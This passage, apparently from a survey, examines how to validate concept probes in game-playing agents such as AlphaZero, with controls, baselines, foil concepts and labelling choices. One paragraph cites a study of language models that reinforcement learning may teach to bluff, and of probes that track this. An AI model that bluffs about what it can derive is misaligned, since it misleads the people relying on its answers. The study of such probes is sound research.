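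*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* probes an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex, using a looser kind of matching. One of the concepts is the bridge, a pair of stones with two ways to connect, so that the opponent can't block both. The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each concept by placing the pattern on an empty board and adding random enemy stones. Boards without the concept had the same statistics, but the pattern's own stones were scattered at random, so a probe can't succeed by counting stones. It might still succeed by detecting that two stones are close together, because scattering usually separates them.

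Hard negatives are examples that lack the concept but that a spurious probe would label as having it, such as closed centres with no outpost. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest collecting them to make probes more robust, and a program that labels positions can supply as many as needed. But adding too many creates a new correlate. If every negative example had a closed centre and 10% of the outposts had an open one, a probe could score 55% by labelling a position "outpost" whenever the centre is open. Hard negatives also correct only false positives. To find out whether the probe misses outposts in open positions, researchers also need more examples of such outposts.

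A shifted test set changes the correlation in the test data but not in the training data. If closed centres occurred with 20% of the outposts and 90% of the other positions, the closed-centre probe's score would fall from 85% to 15%. Random backgrounds and Chess960 are both shifts of this kind. A stable score rules out only the correlates that the shift disrupted, and shuffling the back rank, as Chess960 does, may not change how often outposts and closed centres occur together. A fall is also ambiguous, because a sound probe could score lower if the network processes the new inputs differently.

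Some concepts can't be varied without changing something else. In the pinned queen example from McGrath and colleagues, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check. Removing the attacking piece avoids the check but changes the material balance, and putting a pawn between the attacker and the queen changes the pawn structure. No single pair of positions isolates the danger to the queen. Several pairs with different side effects can narrow down what a probe detects, because a probe that responds only to check would respond to the first edit but not to the other two.

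When one concept is part of another, examples can be matched in only one direction. Every checkmate is also a check, so researchers cannot find examples of checkmate without check. They can still compare checkmates with checks that the king can escape, so that a probe for checkmate cannot succeed by detecting check alone.

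## What the input, the architecture and the probe supply by themselves

A probe can track exactly the concept it is named after without providing evidence of what the agent learned. The concept may be easy to compute from the board, the network's random starting parameters may make it easy to decode, or the probe may compute it itself. To credit training with a concept, we have to know how well a probe would score without training.

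### How an untrained layer can supply a concept

A linear probe can't represent the concept "exactly one of two squares is occupied" if its only inputs are x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for an occupied square and 0 for an empty one. The probe computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so its outputs for the two "yes" cases are w₁ + b and w₂ + b. For the "no" cases, its output is b when both squares are empty and w₁ + w₂ + b when both are occupied. Each pair adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so no cut-off can have both "yes" outputs above it and both "no" outputs below it.

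One more activation solves the problem. The layers of AlphaZero replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU, and with it we can write the concept as

c = x₁ + x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The last term is zero unless both squares are occupied, and then it subtracts 2. The numbers inside the ReLU don't have to be chosen well. Suppose that a layer's random parameters happen to produce h = ReLU(0.7x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5):

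| x₁ | x₂ | h | 2x₁ + x₂ − 5h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The weighted sum in the last column equals the concept. Almost any random activation would work, as long as it is zero for some of the four arrangements and positive for others. The layer has learned nothing, but a linear probe on it can recover the concept, which no linear probe on the inputs can do.

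AlphaZero's input has 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers and each layer has 16,384, so a probe on an untrained layer has many random combinations of the input to choose from. The checkmate threat was decodable even from Hammersborg and Strümke's untrained 6 by 6 agent, although we might expect these combinations to help only with concepts that involve a few neighbouring squares. It is therefore safer to measure what a probe can decode from a random network than to guess.

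### The raw input and the untrained network

One of the two controls McGrath and colleagues named was to train the same probes on the raw input. If a probe does well there, as it does for the number of pieces a side has, the network needn't have done anything. A higher score on a trained layer shows that the network adds something the probe can use, but not that training added it, because the random activation h would also score higher than the raw input.

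Probing an untrained copy of the network addresses this problem, since the copy has the same architecture and input. McGrath and colleagues didn't list this as a control, but their checkpoints start at initialisation and so include an untrained network. The comparison can, however, understate what training contributed. If a probe already scores 0.95 on the random network, training can raise the score by at most 0.05, even if the trained network computes the concept in a new and much more useful way. A single random network may also be unusually good or bad for a particular concept, so averaging over several helps.

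### Random labels and selectivity

The other control McGrath and colleagues named was a random target. They assigned every position a number drawn from a normal distribution and trained probes to predict it. No probe, however powerful, can predict such numbers for new positions. A test score near zero therefore shows that nothing leaked from the training set into the test set, but it doesn't show how much a probe can compute by itself.

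Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to make random labels carry over to new examples. They probed ELMo, a language model that represents each word by numbers that depend on its sentence, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison they built a control task, in which every distinct word gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it in all sentences. "Dog" might always be a verb. A probe can learn this for the words in its training set only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The measure they proposed is

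selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes at the time, had no reliable effect on selectivity.

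Selectivity can also show that probes reach similar accuracy on trained and untrained networks for different reasons. Linear probes for part of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version with untrained layers on top of ELMo's trained word representations. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained version, which suggests that the probe on the untrained version relied more on recognising individual words. The similar accuracies therefore don't show that the trained layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

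High selectivity does not show that training added a property, because random layers produced a selectivity of 20.6, which is already high. For this question, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Control tasks estimate what the probe contributes, so researchers still need the untrained network to estimate what the architecture contributes.

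Researchers also dispute whether control tasks measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a control accuracy of 74.48% for a prompt-based probe, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the representation still contains the answer when labels are random, because each label depends on the word and the representation identifies the word.

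Chess positions rarely repeat, so a chess version has to label something that does. Researchers could create a foil concept by assigning a random yes or no to every combination of the two kings' squares, then train a probe to predict it. If the probe succeeds, it can learn arbitrary rules about where two pieces stand, and its success on a human concept that depends on the location of two pieces would be weak evidence that the agent represents that concept.

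Shuffling labels can also test whether a probe relies on a known correlate of the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will help when transplanted into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurs. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same point in the reasoning. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, with an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. In chess, one could shuffle labels among positions with the same move number or the same material.

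### Description length

Accuracy on a large training set hides how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort as the length of a message. Alice knows the activations and the labels, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice has to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version called the online code, she sends a first block of t₁ labels without any help, which costs log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

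L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Here is an example with invented numbers. There are 1,024 positions and a balanced yes/no concept, so sending the labels uncompressed costs 1,024 bits.

| Labels already sent | Labels in next block | Bits per label, concept A | Bits per label, concept B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
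| 128 | 128 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 256 | 256 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 512 | 512 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The final probes are equally good, but the totals are 282 bits for A and 499 for B. The probe learns A from a few examples but needs hundreds to learn B.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech test using a neural network with two hidden layers as the probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The description length was still shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but their description length was never shorter.

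They also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word representations were random. For parts of speech, the lowest layer gave an accuracy of 91.3% and a description length of 462 kilobits. One random layer improved these to 95.7% and 294 kilobits, and one trained layer improved them to 97.8% and 192 kilobits. The random layer thus achieved 68% of the trained layer's gain in accuracy and 62% of its saving in bits. Description length separates real labels from random ones far better than accuracy does, but its advantage is smaller here, in separating trained networks from untrained ones. For AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues mentioned description length only as a possible improvement.

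### Checkpoints and properties that the task doesn't need

Many probe scores in McGrath and colleagues' plots rose between checkpoints. Training causes such rises, but it can do so without the agent learning the concept. If training makes all the activations larger, for example, a probe can use smaller weights, so a penalty on weights will lower its score less unless researchers rescale the activations first. Researchers could detect this by tracking the score for a foil concept across the same checkpoints. If the score for king safety rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while the score for a foil rises from 0.3 to 0.55, half of the rise for king safety may have nothing to do with king safety.

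A trained network can also encode information that its task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, they put every main verb in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. A probe decoded tense from a network trained on this set with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Guessing would give 50%.

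Much of this information came from word representations learned earlier from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word representations instead, accuracy for this type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. AlphaZero has no such earlier training, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. But 61.4% is still above chance, and the researchers also found that networks could encode a property that appeared in artificial training data only as random noise. A concept can therefore become decodable during self-play without helping the agent win.

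Researchers have begun to look for a link between rising probe scores in language models and the training objective. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) warn that nobody has independently validated the assumption that changes in probe scores follow a model's learning. They followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of two language models, using selectivity as the score. At each checkpoint they also measured how sensitive the training loss was to changes in the activations, and what share of that sensitivity lay along the directions the probe used. They divided this share by the share expected for random directions, took the logarithm, and subtracted the same quantity for a control task. This difference peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the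 larger one. That makes it more plausible that the objective drove the models to learn these concepts. The same measurement would be possible with AlphaZero's loss.

### How powerful a probe should be

McGrath and colleagues preferred simple probes, but Pimentel and colleagues argue for powerful ones in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If the aim is to measure how much information a layer carries about a concept, every probe gives a lower bound on that amount, and the most accurate probe gives the closest bound. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between saying that the layer encodes the concept and saying that the probe has learned the task. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language includes memorising words.

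The argument is sound for the quantity they define, but we can't use that quantity to learn what training did. Stockfish computes its king safety score from the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute it too. That probe would score close to 1 on the raw input, on an untrained network and at every checkpoint. Pimentel and colleagues accept the equivalent conclusion for language, that with perfect probes we would learn about language and not about the network. They recommend working out how to measure ease of extraction instead.

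Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show that real probes don't reach this ideal. They compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations identify both the word and its context, so they must contain at least as much information about parts of speech. Yet the estimates of this information were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the impossible results to limited training data, so even their deep probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract.

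Simple probes, by contrast, can miss information that is present. Hewitt and Liang concluded that one had done so, because it predicted grammatical links between words with 89.0% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for a neural network probe. But more powerful probes don't always do better. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), which uses probes to estimate the reward a language model can expect, the linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.834 with the true values. Seven neural network probes of various sizes had correlations between 0.754 and 0.814, though two of them had slightly smaller average errors.

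The choice of probe for a claim of discovery should depend on which mistake would matter. A linear probe's success on the trained network and failure on the untrained one is better evidence that training made a concept accessible than the same result from a more powerful probe. If a linear probe fails everywhere, a more powerful one has to fail too before we conclude that the agent lacks the concept.

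### Stockfish retrained without a concept

All of these controls compare one probe score with another. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, instead compared probe scores with playing strength. They used Stockfish 15.1, a much later version than the one that supplied McGrath and colleagues' concepts. It evaluates positions with a small neural network, which they trained on positions generated by Leela Chess Zero. They then trained six more networks from scratch, each time excluding every position in which a particular concept was present. Each exclusion removed less than 14% of the data.

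Four of the concepts were advantages that only one side has: a queen, a pair of bishops, a pair of rooks or a pair of knights. Another was that each side has a single bishop and the two stand on opposite colours. The last was a foil, exactly five pawns on dark squares, which they expected to be irrelevant. Each restricted network played 9,000 games against the regular one. The loss in strength is in Elo points, the usual rating scale in chess:

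| Concept withheld | Score against the regular network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The foil made no measurable difference, and the order of the others largely agrees with chess books. To check that the retraining had the intended effect, Pálsson and Björnsson fitted piece values to each network's evaluations. The network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without queen advantages valued the queen about half a pawn less. But the network trained without the knight pair overvalued the second knight.

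They probed the second layer, using a million positions from games on the website Lichess and three types of probe: a linear one, a set of decision trees and a neural network. Queen advantage had the highest probe accuracy and the five pawns had the lowest. The bishop pair and the knight pair had nearly identical accuracy, although the bishop pair was worth 11.7 Elo more. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't reliably rank concepts by how much they matter to the player.

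The following table gives the correlation between probe accuracy and Elo loss across the six concepts. In brackets is the average error, in Elo, when they predicted the loss for one concept from the other five:

| Probe | Accuracy on the regular network | Minus accuracy on the restricted network | Minus accuracy on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 (9.6) | 0.83 (5.7) | 0.64 (10.5) |
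| Decision trees | 0.68 (9.8) | 0.87 (5.8) | 0.67 (10.2) |
| Neural network | 0.73 (8.8) | 0.92 (3.7) | 0.72 (8.9) |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the common practice of judging a concept's importance by a linear probe's accuracy is unreliable, and that a neural network probe combined with retraining does much better. The errors in brackets support the first conclusion more strongly than the correlations do. Predicting each concept's loss as the average of the other five, without a probe, gives an average error of 10.2 Elo. Predicting it from probe accuracy on the regular network reduces that error by at most 1.4 Elo.

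The middle column looks much better, but both of its measures, probe accuracy and playing strength, come from the same retrained network. They could fall together because discarding positions damaged that network more for some concepts than for others. With only six concepts, the correlations are also very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92, and from about −0.2 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.73.

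Pálsson and Björnsson report that subtracting the untrained network's accuracy was not useful in their domain, but they were testing whether it helps predict how much a concept is worth in Elo points. Studies of discovery can still use this baseline, because its purpose is to show how much of a score was there before training. A concept can owe its whole score to training and still be worth few Elo points.

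The restricted networks give more direct evidence about discovery. Probe accuracy fell noticeably when training left out the queen advantage or the bishop pair, but stayed about the same when it left out less important concepts. A probe decoded the knight-pair advantage about as well from a network that had never trained on a position with one as from an unrestricted network. The restricted network still learned from positions with knights, and the probe could assemble the concept from what the network had learned about them. A good score for such a concept therefore doesn't show that the network learned the concept itself. The same problem arises when a probe decodes tense from a network that never needed it.

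In a separate experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson tested the linear probe on a network where the amount of surviving information was known. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to compress a chessboard from 768 numbers to 32. By the end of training, it reconstructed the board almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers had to contain whether White had a queen. Yet the linear probe's accuracy on the compressed layer rose and then declined during training, while accuracy on the reconstructed board kept rising or stayed at 100%. The neural network probe followed the true trend much better. A linear probe's score can therefore decline, as McGrath and colleagues saw for threats and material, while the information stays in the network.

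Pálsson and Björnsson tested only a small number of concepts, and they acknowledge that discarding positions may have removed other useful concepts along with the intended one. Their network is also very different from AlphaZero's. It is shallow and learned from another engine's data instead of its own games, so the experiment tests how to interpret probes but does not show what self-play discovers. Repeating it with AlphaZero would require a new training run for each concept, with that concept also kept out of the self-play games.

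### Probing before and after reinforcement learning

Many recent agents start as language models or robot controllers already trained on human data. For these agents, the relevant baseline is the model just before reinforcement learning, and several studies from 2026 probe the same model before and after that step.

Researchers can compare a model before and after further training with a frozen probe, trained on the earlier model and applied unchanged to the later one, or with a refitted probe, trained afresh each time. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses both on language models that reinforcement learning may teach to bluff. The probes predict whether the answer to a problem can be derived from what the model is given. On one base model the probe was 99% accurate, so later training could hardly have put the information there. In ten runs that collapsed, the frozen probe still ranked problems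 well, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99, but its cut-off no longer separated derivable problems from underivable ones. A positive output meant "derivable", and the average output for underivable problems was now between +2 and +13. Someone who looked only at the frozen probe's yes/no answers could have concluded that training had erased the distinction.

Sometimes reinforcement learning hardly changes the activations that a probe reads. In a preliminary run reported in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the activations of models trained by reinforcement learning alone had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, and the AUC of the base model's safety probe changed by at most 0.002. The paper draws no general conclusion from this, because a model that has barely changed can't show whether probes still work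 after a model changes. For models like these, though, a probe's success after reinforcement learning is almost no evidence about what that training added.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) fits separate probes to the base and reinforcement-learning versions of a language model, so any similarity between the probes' directions doesn't come from sharing weights. A control with shuffled labels reached 48.75% accuracy, close to chance. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar with robot controllers, using probes to predict early in an attempt whether the robot will succeed. Both papers' random-label controls test only for chance and leakage, so they can't show how much the probe computes for itself.

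For a self-play agent, the "before" model is the untrained network, so AlphaZero's checkpoints already form a before-and-after comparison. Adding foil concepts to this comparison would require only new labels and probes, not further training of the agent.

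## How the choice of concepts, positions and labels shapes the result

Before fitting a probe, researchers choose which concepts to probe, which positions to use and how to label those positions. The controls described so far hold these choices fixed, but different choices could have led to a different conclusion about the same agent.

### Concepts that people had already written down

McGrath and colleagues probed for 209 concepts, all defined by people, so they could find only human concepts, whatever else AlphaZero represents.

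The figure of 209 also overstates how many separate concepts they tested. The 93 Stockfish concepts come from only 13 root concepts, such as mobility and king safety, measured separately for each side, for the difference between the sides and for different phases of the game. One of the 13 is the total score, which combines the other 12. The team's own concepts overlap too. For example, one is whether a side has a passed pawn, and another is how many it has.

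Probes for overlapping concepts tend to succeed or fail together, but not always. If one linear probe predicts White's score and another predicts Black's, subtracting the second from the first gives a linear probe for the difference. Suppose both probes have an r² of 0.95 and independent errors, and the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. Most of the variation in the scores cancels out in the difference while the errors add up, so the probe for the difference has an r² of only 0.5. The 209 results therefore amount to more than 13 independent tests but far fewer than 209.

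Researchers also tend to test concepts that are easy to obtain. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains why they still take concepts from Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016. Stockfish's developers made a neural network its main evaluation in 2020 and removed the handwritten one in 2023, so versions since then have no readable evaluation terms. A list of concepts from Stockfish 8 leaves out whatever its programmers couldn't express in code or didn't think worth the computing time.

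### What a fair set of foils would look like

A fair foil should be computable from the board, or nearly so, like every human concept on the list. McGrath and colleagues' random labels were pure noise, so they can't serve as foils. The "five pawns on dark squares" concept qualifies, but one foil can't show how often foils succeed.

Researchers can make a foil by keeping the form of a human concept and changing its content. In a knight fork, a knight attacks two enemy pieces more valuable than itself. A foil could replace the knight's L-shaped jump with a jump of exactly two squares along a row, column or diagonal. Both versions involve up to eight target squares, all within two rows and columns of the knight, so AlphaZero's layers could detect either one about as easily. No chess piece jumps this way, so a player has little reason to look for the foil. For a concept that adds up weighted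 terms, researchers could shuffle the weights, for instance by counting a pawn as 5 and a queen as 1.

A foil should be true about as often as its human counterpart, and probes should predict the two about equally well, both from the raw board and from an untrained network. The foil should also have little correlation with the human concept or with the result of the game, which would rule out some of the shuffled weights. A program should generate the foils by rules fixed in advance, because researchers who pick them by hand may choose ones they expect to fail.

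The Hex study, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, uses a similar control. It shuffles the cells of every board in the same way and subtracts the probe's accuracy on the shuffled boards from its accuracy on the real ones. A bridge then becomes a fixed but meaningless arrangement of the same number of stones. But the shuffled boards are unlike any from a real game, so the agent's activations may be less informative for reasons unrelated to bridges. Foils defined on ordinary positions avoid this problem.

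### How many successful probes are right

Suppose researchers test 100 human concepts, of which 30 are truly in the agent. The test passes 95% of those 30, or 28.5 on average. It also passes 40% of the other 70, which is 28. Only 28.5 of the 56.5 passes are real, or about half, even though the test rarely misses a concept that is there. In general,

share of passes that are real = B × T / (B × T + (1 − B) × F)

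where B is the share of tested concepts that are in the agent, T is the pass rate for those concepts, and F is the pass rate for the rest. With T at 95%, the formula gives:

| Concepts in the agent (B) | F = 40% | F = 10% | F = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 51% | 68% |
| 30% | 50% | 80% | 89% |
| 60% | 78% | 93% | 97% |

Nobody knows B in advance, but foils make it possible to estimate it. If foils pass 40% of the time and human concepts pass 56.5% of the time, then

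B = (0.565 − F) / (T − F) = 0.165 / 0.55 = 0.3

The estimate of B hardly depends on T, since raising T to 100% only lowers it to 0.275. It depends more on F, which has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 foils. Shifting F by that much in either direction changes the estimate to 0.23 or 0.36. The formula also assumes that human concepts missing from the agent pass as often as foils do. They probably pass more often, because many human concepts correlate with who is winning, and a strong agent is bound to track that. If so, the true B is lower than the estimate.

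McGrath and colleagues published plots for all their concepts, including the failures, so they didn't inflate the pass rate by hiding bad results. But without a pass rate for foils, we can't tell how many of their successes to discount. Picking the best layer or run can also inflate a pass rate.

### Where the positions come from

McGrath and colleagues used human games partly to keep the positions the same for every checkpoint. If the positions had come from each checkpoint's own games, a concept might have become more or less common as the agent's play changed, which could have altered the scores. But human games contain human habits. If people mostly create outposts in closed positions and AlphaZero creates them everywhere, a probe trained on human games may learn a correlation that doesn't hold in AlphaZero's own games.

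Hammersborg and Strümke kept human habits out of their data by taking positions from their agents' own games. They used many checkpoints and noisy moves so that the data wouldn't favour the models they were testing. They warn that simulated examples need to represent what an agent would meet in its real environment.

The choice of labelled pictures can greatly affect which concepts the units of an image classifier appear to represent. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They applied the same methods to the same network with two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). When they labelled 123 of its units by the concept that activated each one most, 60 units got very different labels from the two collections. For example, one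 unit was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

They also trained probes for 32 concepts on each collection. The probes worked reasonably well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the two directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. For "rock", the AUC was 0.93 on one collection and 0.83 on the other, and the cosine was slightly negative. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the images in the two collections differ too much: 12% of the Pascal images contain a dog, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k. Some of the difference may also be noise, since even two probes trained on separate halves of one collection can have quite different directions. Either way, a researcher who used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the direction they found.

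One recommendation is to use data similar to what the network was trained on. For AlphaZero, this means self-play games, which conflicts with McGrath and colleagues' wish for a set of positions that doesn't change with the agent. A fixed set drawn from many checkpoints, as in Hammersborg and Strümke's study, would largely satisfy both. Researchers could also train a probe on human games and test it on self-play games, and vice versa. If the score stays high in both tests, it probably doesn't depend on the habits of either kind of player.

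### Rare concepts and clear examples

Researchers usually balance the labelled set when a concept is rare, which changes what the score means. Suppose a probe detects 90% of the positions with a certain fork and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. It is 90% accurate on a balanced set. But if the fork occurs in 2% of real positions, the probe would make 18 correct detections and 98 false alarms per 1,000 positions, so about 84% of its detections would be wrong. The balanced score therefore shows that the layer contains information about the fork, but not that the agent could rely on the probe's direction to recognise forks in play.

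Selecting clear examples can raise a probe's accuracy further. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) uses Stockfish 8 to score 200,000 positions from Lichess for each concept, then trains probes of Leela Chess Zero on 20,000 of them, half positive and half negative. The result of a design like this depends on which tenth of the positions researchers keep. Suppose a probe's output correlates at 0.5 with the engine's score, and both follow a bell curve. If researchers label above-average scores positive and test the probe on every position, it is right 67% of the time. If they test it only on positions with the top and bottom 5% of scores, the same probe is right 88% of the time.

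Lomasov and colleagues had experts choose Chess960 positions that clearly exemplified each concept, while matching the complexity of their standard chess positions. This makes the labels more reliable, but the scores can't show whether the network represents less clear cases that players also have to judge, such as outposts that are only slightly useful. The choice of positions alone can also change a score. For centre control, their best type of probe was at most 77.2% accurate in the three tests already described, but 82.8% accurate when the standard and Chess960 positions were combined for both training and testing.

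### Labels that contain a judgement

Some labels are matters of fact, such as whether a rook stands on an open file. Others, such as Stockfish's score for threats, combine facts with a judgement about how much each one matters. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that using Stockfish 8 as the ground truth is arbitrary, since other engines and other versions of Stockfish would give different scores. They also acknowledge that Stockfish's formula isn't the same as a grandmaster's assessment of a position. When a probe for the threats score does badly, the agent may not compute the threats, or it may compute them but weigh them differently from Stockfish.

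The layer that researchers probe affects whether a disagreement between the agent and Stockfish about value lowers the probe's accuracy. Suppose there are two unrelated kinds of threat, a and b, that vary equally. Stockfish's score is 3a + b, but the agent weighs them as a + 3b. While a layer still stores a and b separately, a linear probe can be fitted to predict Stockfish's score perfectly. Once the agent keeps only its own weighted sum, the best possible r² is 0.36. This would produce the pattern that McGrath and colleagues found for threats and imbalance, which were easier to decode from early layers than from later ones. Researchers could test this explanation by probing for a and b separately at each layer.

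*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that because Stockfish 8's terms are interpretable functions of the position, it doesn't matter that newer engines are stronger. This is a reasonable basis for concluding that a network tracks Stockfish's formula for king safety, but a less convincing one for concluding that the network understands king safety as a grandmaster would.

McGrath and colleagues don't compute all of their labels from a formula. One group of concepts records whether the next move in the archived game was a capture on a particular square. This label depends on what a person decided to do, so even a perfect description of the position couldn't always predict it.

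### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Relabelling the same data can reverse a conclusion. The best example is Othello-GPT, although it is a sequence model rather than a reinforcement learning agent. In Othello, players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to predict a legal next move from the list of moves so far. They never showed it the board or rewarded it for winning, and their main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves.

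Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move:

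| Study | Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | linear | black, white, empty | 79.6% |
| Li and colleagues | nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe can't recover a disc's colour from a network that separately stores whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1, but a weighted sum of m and t can't produce their product. The same weight on m that identifies black discs on Black's turns identifies white discs on White's turns. The probe can still recognise empty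 squares, so if about half the squares are empty and it guesses the colour of the rest, it will be right about 75% of the time, which is very close to what Nanda and colleagues found.

The two sets of labels make a good comparison because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other, and both were tested with the same type of probe on the same network. The gap of about 25 points is therefore evidence of how the network encodes the board. The other baseline, an untrained network, is less useful. Probes on it scored only 34% to 37%, although always answering "empty" would be right about half the time.

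Later work suggests that the board representation isn't specific to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that they all learned the board layout and represented it with very similar features.

AlphaZero's designers had avoided this problem by always giving the network the board from the side of the player to move. McGrath and colleagues labelled their concepts accordingly, as "mine" and "opponent". If they had used "White" and "Black" throughout, they might have missed concepts that the network represents.

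### Agents built from human concepts

Some researchers impose human concepts on purpose. In a concept-based agent, one part converts each state into a list of yes/no concepts, such as "the ball is moving left", and the policy chooses an action using only that list. People can then trace a bad action to a wrong concept value and correct that value. Because people built the concepts into the agent, finding them there is not a discovery.

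The designers still have to decide which concepts to include. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose choosing concepts by their relevance to decisions, so that two states that call for different actions should differ in at least one chosen concept. Their example has four states in a circle, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can stay where it is or move one step either way, and it earns 1 per step in states 1 and 3 and nothing in 2 and 4. If its only concept is "the number is even", it can stay in the odd states and move out of the even ones, which is the best possible policy. With only the concept "the number is divisible by 3", it can't distinguish states 1, 2 and 4, so it has to move in all three, even though it should stay in state 1. Its average total reward is then 9.1 instead of 9.5.

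To compare concept sets, Raman and colleagues use the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and playing well afterwards. The abstraction error ε is the largest difference in Q, for any action, between two states that the chosen concepts can't tell apart. They show that the agent loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with an agent that can see everything, where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The bound can be very loose. The rewards in the example fit γ = 0.9, which gives ε = 0 for "even" and ε = 1.9 for "divisible by 3". The bound for the second concept is then 380, while the actual loss is never more than 0.9.

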